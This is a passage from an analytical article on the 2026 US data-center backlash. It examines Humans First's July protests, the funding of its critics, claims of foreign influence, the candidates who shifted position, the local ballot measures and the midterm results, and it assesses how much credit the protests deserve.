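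Kremer also defended her own record. She said she hadn't known what effective altruism was until a couple of months earlier, and that some of her team probably still didn't. "If I were for sale, I would have sold out a long time ago," she told Transformer. Her long career in conservative politics makes it hard to believe that she is secretly working for the left. But it doesn't show who funds the group, and a sincere organizer may accept money from people whose larger aims she doesn't share.

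"We've been loyal supporters of the president from the very beginning," Humans First spokesman Chris Barron told Axios, adding that he was confident Trump would come to understand what his party's base wanted. Barron and Kremer have personally supported Trump from the beginning, but the organization began with two CAIS employees and a left-wing coalition.

Transformer is the main source on the loan, and its main funder is Coefficient Giving. Transformer disclosed this in the article, which also reports details unflattering to Humans First, including that the debt appears to be overdue and that Kremer refused to give the amount. Transformer's judgment that the criticism "isn't widespread" deserves more caution, because Fox News, the Daily Wire and Townhall had all published versions of it by the time the article appeared in August.

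### The critics' own backers

Schachtel is a senior policy adviser at Innovation Council Action, a pro-AI group that launched in March 2026, the same month as his essay. It isn't clear whether he already worked there when he wrote it. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, founded the group.

Two of the Innovation Council's three directors are senior executives at Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm that David Sacks founded, according to a Utah filing described in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* (Hashim, 2026). Craft said it had not donated to the group and was not involved with it, and that employees may serve on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. Sacks endorsed the group when it launched. Curtis's article in Townhall, which accused Humans First of lying about being conservative, praised the Innovation Council's work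 and reproduced two of its posts.

Some of the attention Schachtel's work receives may also be paid for. More than 80 influencers on X have probably taken money to promote articles that mostly favor the AI industry, including some of Schachtel's, according to Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026). The investigation traced the posts through tracking links associated with Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays influencers for each click or other action. Urban Legend declined to comment. The Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic, campaigns on AI and is not neutral, but other people can check the tracking links.

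Nathan Leamer, another of Kremer's critics, runs the advocacy arm of the super PAC Leading the Future. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and the Brockmans have given the PAC a combined $75 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Andreessen called Thayer's discovery about Action Network "concerning".

These ties are a good reason to check the critics' claims, but they don't make the claims false. Schachtel, for example, named the right incorporators. The ties do undermine the suggestion that only one side has wealthy patrons. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 posts attacking AI safety advocates in September and traced much of the activity to accounts linked to the industry, its political groups and the White House. He wrote that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets." He also acknowledged that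 AI safety groups are well funded and that some of the most active critics had no known connection to the industry.

### Who turned up?

The best evidence comes from Kenilworth, New Jersey, where the protesters Transformer interviewed had varied politics and mostly knew Humans First only by name. They had come because of CoreWeave's data center. Renee Spaziani sarcastically credited the company with a "significantly amazing job connecting people from all different walks of life".

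The local coalition had already been fighting the project at council meetings, so neither CAIS nor Kremer can have created the opposition there. Kat Tenbarge, who attended for Spitfire News and had been suspicious of Humans First since March, described a similar crowd. Tenbarge doesn't share Transformer's funder, which makes the account better corroboration. However, Kenilworth is only one of 142 sites, and protesters in a conservative county might have known Kremer's name.

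Fox News, though hostile to the movement, found something similar. The Humans First website listed a chapter of the Illinois Green Party as an organizer of a protest outside Chicago. Alexandria Keating-Sofiakis, a congressional candidate affiliated with the party, organized one about 50 miles northwest of the city and called data centers a "cross-partisan problem". Protesters in Gilroy, California, held signs against Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Curtis concluded that "a network of Green Party figures and Democratic Party-aligned activists" was behind Humans First.

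The network isn't very hidden, since its members appear on Humans First's own website. Humans First had invited local groups to sign themselves up, and some of those that accepted were left-wing. Their involvement seriously weakens the claim that 18 July was a conservative protest, but it doesn't weaken the claim that the protest was grassroots, because a Green Party chapter volunteering to hold a local rally is a clear example of grassroots activity.

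Fox News also reviewed footage of five protests and found them sparsely attended. The Innovation Council posted that "turnout says people aren't buying it." Low turnout is a fair criticism of a group that had promised huge rallies, but it fits poorly with the theory that a powerful network is behind the group, since an organization with millions of dollars to spend on appearances could have paid to bus people in.

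Humans First therefore deserves less credit for the protests than either its supporters or its critics suppose. The people in Kenilworth belonged to a real local movement, but they weren't members of Humans First and hadn't committed to its wider agenda on AI. Kremer gave them a protest date and a website, and in return she could count them in a national total. In August, she said that Humans First would start training grassroots organizers more deliberately. If volunteers from that training run local chapters and raise their own money, the group will have a much better claim to be a movement itself.

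### Were the protest photographs fake?

Logan Dobson of Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, claimed that zooming in on photographs in a Humans First post showed that the protesters were AI-generated. Transformer reported the claim and said it appeared to be incorrect, but did not explain why.

Zooming in is a weak test of whether a photograph is genuine. Phone cameras automatically sharpen and smooth pictures, and social media sites compress them, which can distort distant faces and lettering on signs. The original files would be better evidence, as would pictures of the same people taken by somebody else.

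The protests took place, even if a photograph of them was fake. Several journalists were in the crowd in Kenilworth, and AFP photographed protesters in Florida. Fox News and the Innovation Council based their criticism on footage of real but thinly attended rallies.

### Does foreign influence drive the opposition?

On 4 June 2026, two weeks before Humans First announced its protests, three House Republicans asked the FBI to look into the opposition to data centers. Their letter, led by Energy and Commerce Committee chair Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, went to FBI Director Kash Patel and to a White House advisory council on science and technology that Sacks now chairs. They claimed "strong evidence" that influence campaigns linked to China were partly responsible for the opposition, and requested a briefing by 18 June, according to *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition*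 (Portuondo, 2026).

They relied on two reports, one from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, and one from Power The Future. TechRadar's *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-data center sentiment* describes Power The Future as an energy group that pushes for greater use of fossil fuels. The reports point to funding relationships, similar messages and shared ideology but, as Portuondo noted, they don't establish that any foreign government coordinated with a particular American campaign.

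Similar messages are especially weak evidence when the subject is in the news. The Bitcoin Policy Institute cited Chinese state media stories about rising energy costs and the backlash against data centers, but WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* (2026) pointed out that American outlets have published many stories on both.

There is better evidence of a small covert operation. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments, according to OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026). The operators posed as Americans and generated comments and comic strips blaming data centers for higher electricity costs. Fake accounts on X then posted them beside links to genuine news stories. One complaint was that data centers were raising prices in a grid operator's capacity auctions. The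 market monitor for PJM, the eastern grid operator, has also blamed data centers for much of such an increase, so the complaint was largely true.

OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout", meaning that the posts didn't spread much beyond the accounts that published them. This finding is more credible because OpenAI is building data centers and would benefit if people blamed China for the opposition. Dina Sadek of Graphika, a social media analysis company, told WIRED that "domestic US actors are leading the online anti-data center conversation."

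Pro-AI groups have collected other foreign posts, but told Axios they couldn't say precisely how many came from China or its proxies. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) lists some of their examples. A Facebook page called "Indiana Life", which had 44,000 followers and repeatedly warned about data centers in the state, was run from Bangladesh. Sadek said pages like this may exist only to make money. An account based in Africa had repeated a story, drawn from New York Times reporting, about a Meta data center in Georgia.

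Budowich called for "immediate congressional attention" to the foreign accounts. Innovation Council Action has promoted two explanations for the backlash: its founder attributes it to foreigners, and its adviser attributes it to effective altruists. Foreigners and effective altruists could both be active, but neither explanation accounts for the hundreds of local groups that existed before Humans First organized any data center protests.

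Republicans kept asking for investigations after the protests. On 21 July, six House members wrote to the Justice Department about foreign-linked groups (Rep. Gooden's office, 2026). They named the Party for Socialism and Liberation and the China-based businessman Neville Roy Singham, whom they accused of funding a network of socialist nonprofits. They did not name Humans First. They cited Fox News reports of a grand jury investigation into Singham's funding, which may produce evidence about those groups but is not a finding against them. In September, two House Republicans also alleged that China was using American nonprofits to campaign against data centers (Nomani and Mizell, 2026, *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*).

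Trump's view changed over the summer. On the day of Guthrie's letter, he was asked whether China was funding the opposition and replied, "No, I'm not worried about it." By September, according to *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* (Klippenstein, 2026), he was posting that opposition to AI was a conspiracy leading back to China. Two days after those posts began, the Justice Department warned that people who further a foreign power's goals, including at public demonstrations, may have to notify the government. The warning didn't identify any protests, and Klippenstein, a critic of the administration, inferred that it was aimed at opponents of AI. The main law on foreign agents covers people who act at a foreign principal's request or under its direction, so it doesn't cover a resident who merely wants the same thing as China.

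Guthrie's own Kentucky district has opponents of data centers. At least two counties there, Breckinridge and Daviess, have passed one-year moratoriums, according to E&E News' *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home* (2026). A third, Meade County, which has about 30,000 residents, voted down a data center after 3,000 people signed a petition against it.

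## What changed between July and the November elections

In the three and a half months after the protests, politicians in both parties turned against data centers, and voters sided with opponents of data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. There is little evidence that the protests caused much of this. Opponents were already winning before July, and most of the politicians who changed position had an election rival attacking them over data centers.

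Humans First tried to build on the protests, and by 22 July Kremer was meeting lawmakers in Congress. Google and Microsoft already supported the main data center bill in Congress, the Ratepayer Protection Act, so she probably deserves little credit for its progress. The group seems not to have influenced the White House, and Trump kept promoting data centers all summer.

### Candidates change their positions

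Many of the shifts came in August, in states with close races. In Michigan, the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed called for state and federal moratoriums days before winning his party's Senate primary, Axios reported. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee, backed a one-year moratorium in the state in mid-August.

Governor Greg Abbott of Texas paused new grid approvals on 3 August, less than a year after boasting that Google's investment made the state "the epicenter of AI development." By then, his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, was running an advertisement in which a chatbot blamed Abbott and data centers for rising electricity bills, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

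Democrats changed course too. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania said in 2025 that he was "proud" of a $20 billion Amazon investment in data centers, but on 18 August he signed an executive order against "predatory developers". His Republican challenger, Stacy Garrity, had accused him of eagerly welcoming them and wanted an indefinite pause on new projects. Each ran advertisements calling the other too friendly to data centers.

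Tom Tiffany, the Republican candidate for governor of Wisconsin, had called data centers "exciting new technology" a few months earlier. He now wanted to repeal their tax incentives and nicknamed his opponent "Data Center David Crowley". Chuck Gray won the Republican primary for Wyoming's only House seat after promising to "stop data centers" and calling for a federal ban. His position goes much further than that of Humans First.

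The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which works to elect Republican senators, sent AI companies a one-page memo on 19 August, mainly about Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. His Democratic challenger, Sherrod Brown, had spent millions of dollars on advertisements calling Husted "the face of data centers". In the memo, the committee called the issue "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". It wanted the industry to pay for an advertising campaign in its own defense. Governor Hochul of New York called the request "tone deaf".

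The same memo recommended local votes and data centers that pay for their own utilities. It claimed that "by overwhelming margins" Americans preferred a Republican with that position to a Democrat who would stop construction. The Washington Examiner's *GOP gives candidates room to break on data centers* (2026) quotes the full sentence, which adds that the Democrat's plan would make America lose the AI race to China. If pollsters used that wording, the margins partly measure how voters feel about losing to China.

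Party officials told candidates to do what suited their districts. One Republican strategist cited Representatives Tom Barrett of Michigan and Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania as good examples of members who had distanced themselves from the president on data centers.

### "Let Data reign"

Trump at first tolerated Republican opposition to data centers. "If a Republican's against the data center, that's OK with me," he told reporters in the week of the memo. He acknowledged that data centers could use "a little public relations help."

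At the end of August he was much less accommodating. He posted that communities should reject data centers only "if they want to end up being backwards and poor", and called on the country to "let Data reign".

Several Republicans objected at once. Representative Tim Burchett of Tennessee said, "I guess I'm backwards and poor," according to NOTUS's *Trump’s Call to ‘Let Data Reign’ Clashes with Republicans’ Caution*. Darren Bailey, the party's candidate for governor of Illinois, wrote that he and the president "don't see eye to eye on this issue". Bresnahan promoted his Local Control Protections Act, a bill to leave the decision to communities. The bill is close to what Humans First was asking for, though nothing suggests he got the idea from the group.

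The post hurt candidates who had already changed their stance on data centers. El-Sayed told voters that Trump's view was "Mike Rogers' position on data centers", although Rogers had called for a moratorium about two weeks earlier.

Vice President JD Vance took a softer line on a visit to Michigan. He estimated that "probably 99%" of the backlash came from places where a data center means higher utility bills. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Gallup's finding that only about one in five opponents mentioned economic costs such as bills when asked for their reasons.

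### The bus tour

Humans First's "AI Data Center Revolt" bus tour became public on 20 August, the day after the NRSC's memo. Talcott reported in September that the route ran through key midterm states and would further complicate tight races for Republicans. Kremer sat on the Republican National Committee, but two months before an election her tour was drawing attention to an issue on which her party's president was unpopular.

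One stop was Lincoln, a small city in central Illinois (Raju, 2026, *Data Center Revolt bus tour stops in Lincoln*). In April, a local chapter of the progressive network Indivisible had protested on the courthouse lawn there against a data center that the company Hut 8 planned outside Latham, a nearby village. Lincoln Daily News' *Logan County Indivisible holds peaceful protest of proposed data center* (2026) describes printed T-shirts, information packets, a petition and live music, which suggests a fairly well-organized group. As in July, Humans First was bringing national attention to a fight that others had started.

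Crowd figures for the tour are hard to find, so it's unclear whether it drew more people than the July protests. A tour with small crowds can still have an effect if local television covers each stop, but measuring that would require counting the coverage.

### Forty-one ballot measures

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers. They chose the more restrictive option in 40, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial developments, including data centers.

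Ohio had 21 of the measures, spread over 18 communities, and opponents of data centers won all 21. These are the results with published vote shares:

| Place in Ohio | What the measure did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perry | required developers seeking tax breaks to give financial guarantees | more than 87% in favor |
| Trenton | banned large data centers | 80% in favor |
| Wilmington | four measures to rezone land for a data center | about 80% against each |
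| Piqua | banned data centers within city limits | about two to one in favor |

The figures come from Rogelberg's *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (2026) and *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*, an Ohio Capital Journal article reprinted by The Highland County Press.

The measure in Perry, a village on Lake Erie, won the largest share of the vote of the four and is the only one that would let a data center go ahead on stricter terms. A developer that takes a tax break there must post a bond to back its promises of local tax revenue, which is very close to the accountability that the July organizers wanted. The result shows that such terms can be popular, but not that voters generally prefer them to bans, since it comes from one village and bans elsewhere also won easily.

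In Piqua, voters also removed the mayor, the vice mayor and another commissioner, who had approved a data center for Meta a year earlier, The Highland County Press reported. Festus voters had removed four council members in much the same way in April.

The votes' effect on specific projects is less certain. Organizers in Trenton hope their ban will keep out an 18-building Amazon campus, but it probably won't affect a four-building one already under construction nearby. Ashville voted to block a campus that a developer had already started building, and the developer has an obvious reason to sue. Sunbury residents voted for a 25 MW limit with a possible Amazon project in mind, but after the vote it was still unclear whether the project would go ahead.

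Outside Ohio, the measures varied more. Voters in one Wisconsin community required a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million, a rule similar to Port Washington's. Data center opponents won all seven measures in Illinois, though some were only advisory. Counts of the national total differ slightly. *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of 46 measures that had passed or were about to, including at least 17 outright bans on large data centers.

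### Senators and governors

Democrats won both houses of Congress, and critics of data centers won several of the races in which the issue had been most prominent:

- In Ohio, Brown beat Husted, as the NRSC had feared.
- In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat Senator Darline Graham, whom Andrews's advertisements called "Data Center Darline". Graham had received $4.5 million from AI donors.
- In Michigan, El-Sayed beat Rogers.
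- In Texas, Hinojosa beat Abbott.

Democrats also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia. All three new governors have promised moratoriums on new data centers, according to *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026).

Three Republicans changed sides on data centers and still lost. Rogers had backed a moratorium, Abbott had paused grid approvals and Bresnahan had openly disagreed with Trump. Voters may have doubted their sincerity. They may also have wanted to vote against any Republican that year, in which case a candidate's views on data centers would hardly have mattered. Gray won in Wyoming, but in a primary, where party loyalty couldn't decide the result.

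Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans it listed as defeated were AI "boosters", based on the magazine's ratings of every member of Congress on AI policy. This does not by itself show that the issue influenced voters, because Republicans in Congress already lean toward the booster side on data centers, averaging 3.64 on a scale from 1 to 5. If most Republicans are boosters, most defeated Republicans will be too. A better test would compare the defeated Republicans with those in similar districts who kept their seats. In the Senate, only two of the five defeated Republicans had booster scores.

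### Did data centers decide the election?

Kremer had predicted that data centers would be a defining issue, and an NBC exit poll partly supports this. About three-quarters of voters said they opposed data centers in their communities, and 56% called the issue a major or crucial factor in their vote. But exit polls tend to inflate such figures, because voters asked about one issue can easily say it mattered and say the same about several others.

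Post-election analyses disagree about how much the backlash against AI mattered. Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers "helped fuel" the Democrats' victories. Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an article for Transformer, that AI had played a role but did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. Transformer is devoted to AI policy and would have gained from calling this the AI election, which makes the article's modest conclusion more convincing.

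The size of the Democratic victory also supports Hashim. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats flipped at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts. They won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932. A swing that large and widespread probably had a national cause. Weeks before the election, the Republican strategist Doug Heye had told NOTUS that Trump's approval rating would matter far more than data centers.

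Ohio's Senate race is the most likely exception. The NRSC wrote that data centers were hurting Husted more than anything else. It was asking the industry for money, so it had a reason to exaggerate. But Brown evidently agreed, since he made the issue central to his campaign. *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election* (Gearino, 2026) called Ohio the epicenter of the movement.

Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee, was therefore right about Piqua and Wilmington, and possibly about all of Ohio. Nationally, data centers were one of several issues that hurt Republicans, along with the cost of living, corruption and Trump himself.

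### The law after the election

The new governors don't take office until January 2027, so their moratoriums were still promises in early December. Hashim reported that Goldman Sachs had warned short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of planned US data center capacity. Rike and Buchanan expect a lot of new capacity to open in 2027 regardless, because companies are already building it, but they are less sure about 2028 and later.

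In Ohio, the group Conserve Ohio wants to amend the state constitution to ban data centers that draw more than 25 MW. Nine communities passed local measures modeled on its proposal. After the election, the group asked state lawmakers to pass a 12-month moratorium before the end of the year.

Conserve Ohio hopes to put the amendment on the ballot in 2027, but November's record turnout made that harder, according to *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (Kasler, 2026). Ohio requires signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. High turnout in November, when opponents had 21 wins, therefore raised the number of signatures they need.

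Congress had not passed a data center law by the election. The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act in September, but the Senate had not. Husted, its Senate sponsor, was defeated and will not be in the new Congress. Hashim expects strong legislation on advanced AI models in early 2027 and thinks that even data center moratoriums "may be on the table", though Trump would have to sign any such bill. Humans First opposes a national moratorium but supports testing and approval of powerful models, so it could get a law it wants from a Congress run by the other party.

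### What can the July protests take credit for?

Nearly every trend that continued after 18 July had begun well before it. Abigail Spanberger won Virginia's governorship in 2025 while arguing that data centers should "pay their fair share" for electricity, as GZERO Media noted. By that December, opposition had reached conservative areas, as *A grassroots NIMBY revolt is turning voters in Republican strongholds* (Roytburg, 2025) describes. In March 2026, Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed a local data center. At that time, Humans First was only just going public and had a different campaign.

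Local governments were also acting by then. Huron County, Michigan, passed a three-year moratorium in May, and opponents had some success in Champaign County, Illinois, according to MPR News' *As people protest data centers across the Heartland, lawmakers rush to regulate* (2026).

Campaign advertisements against data centers also predated the protests. A Bloomberg analysis found that at least 12 Republican candidates for Congress or governor had run them, and that Republicans made up nearly half of all candidates who had campaigned against data centers since December 2025. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Candidates Break With Trump as Polls Flash Warning* (2026) summarized the analysis in early July, more than a week before the protests.

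The ballot measures make a slightly better case for Humans First, because most of them appeared late. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed at least five in four states in the spring and 41 in November. But opponents were already turning to the ballot by 22 June, when Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Opponents Trying to Use the Ballot* (2026) described the trend. Most local questions in Ohio are due by early August for a November vote, so many campaigns there must have been gathering signatures, or about to, before the protests on 18 July.

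In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, a local dispute led to a vote within five months, without a national campaign. In June, a company proposed a 150 MW gas plant there that would sell its power to a data center next door. Angela Huffman, a farmer who runs the group Farm Action, read about it in the newspaper. In November, the city's voters banned data centers.

A comparison by state also shows no sign that protests led to ballot measures. Ohio had more than half of the country's measures, but it isn't among the six states where Reuters counted the most protests. California had eight protests and one measure, and Florida had seven protests and one measure. The comparison is rough because states have different rules about who can put a question on the ballot.

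Campaign advertising is another reason for doubt. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centers, according to Newsweek. There were 142 protests, and some drew a dozen people. A voter in a contested state was far more likely to see one of Brown's advertisements than a Humans First rally.

The best argument that the protests had some effect is that politicians changed position soon afterward. Texas had 18 protests, the most of any state, and Abbott paused grid approvals 16 days later. But Abbott had a strong opponent who was attacking him on this issue, and the protest in Tyler drew only about a dozen people. Rogers, Shapiro and Tiffany were under similar pressure from rivals. It's hard to imagine any of the four changing position without the election, which might have been enough even if there had been no protests.

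The day did have modest effects. It probably changed how people talked about the opposition, because the figures of 142 protests and 42 states made it easy to describe hundreds of separate disputes as one movement. Austin McCoy's *The Fight Against Big Tech's AI Takeover Must Continue Past the Midterms* (2026), published on election day, linked to Reuters' article about the protests when claiming that "masses of Americans" had risen against AI. The protests also made Kremer better known, which presumably helped her tour get national coverage.

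### What would show an effect?

The clearest sign that the protests had an effect would be people who became active because of them, such as first-time hosts who went on to speak at hearings, run for office or start local groups. Eva Cardona, for example, had never organized a protest before the one in Tyler. Humans First has the hosts' contact details from its website and could ask them what they did next.

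A jump in the number of local opposition groups after July would also be suggestive evidence, since Data Center Watch's count of opposition groups had barely grown between March and June. The evidence would be stronger if the new groups appeared in places that held a protest and had no group before. If the number rose everywhere, the increase would more likely reflect the election campaign.

The best-documented protest sites provide no evidence that the protests stopped a project. Hernando County had adopted its moratorium before the protest in Spring Hill. In Imperial County, a judge threw out the data center's approval in September, but the dispute had been in court since the spring. In Kenilworth, people were still protesting against CoreWeave's data center on 21 October, outside the same municipal building as in July.

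Researchers could also compare protest sites that had bad weather on 18 July with similar sites that didn't, because rain keeps people away from a rally but doesn't otherwise change their opinion of data centers. Economists did this for the Tea Party's rallies of April 2009. Places with dry weather had larger rallies, and more of their voters chose Republicans in 2010. But those rallies drew hundreds of thousands of people. In July 2026, good weather might have meant 40 protesters at a site instead of 12, and the effect of such a small difference would be very hard to find in election results.
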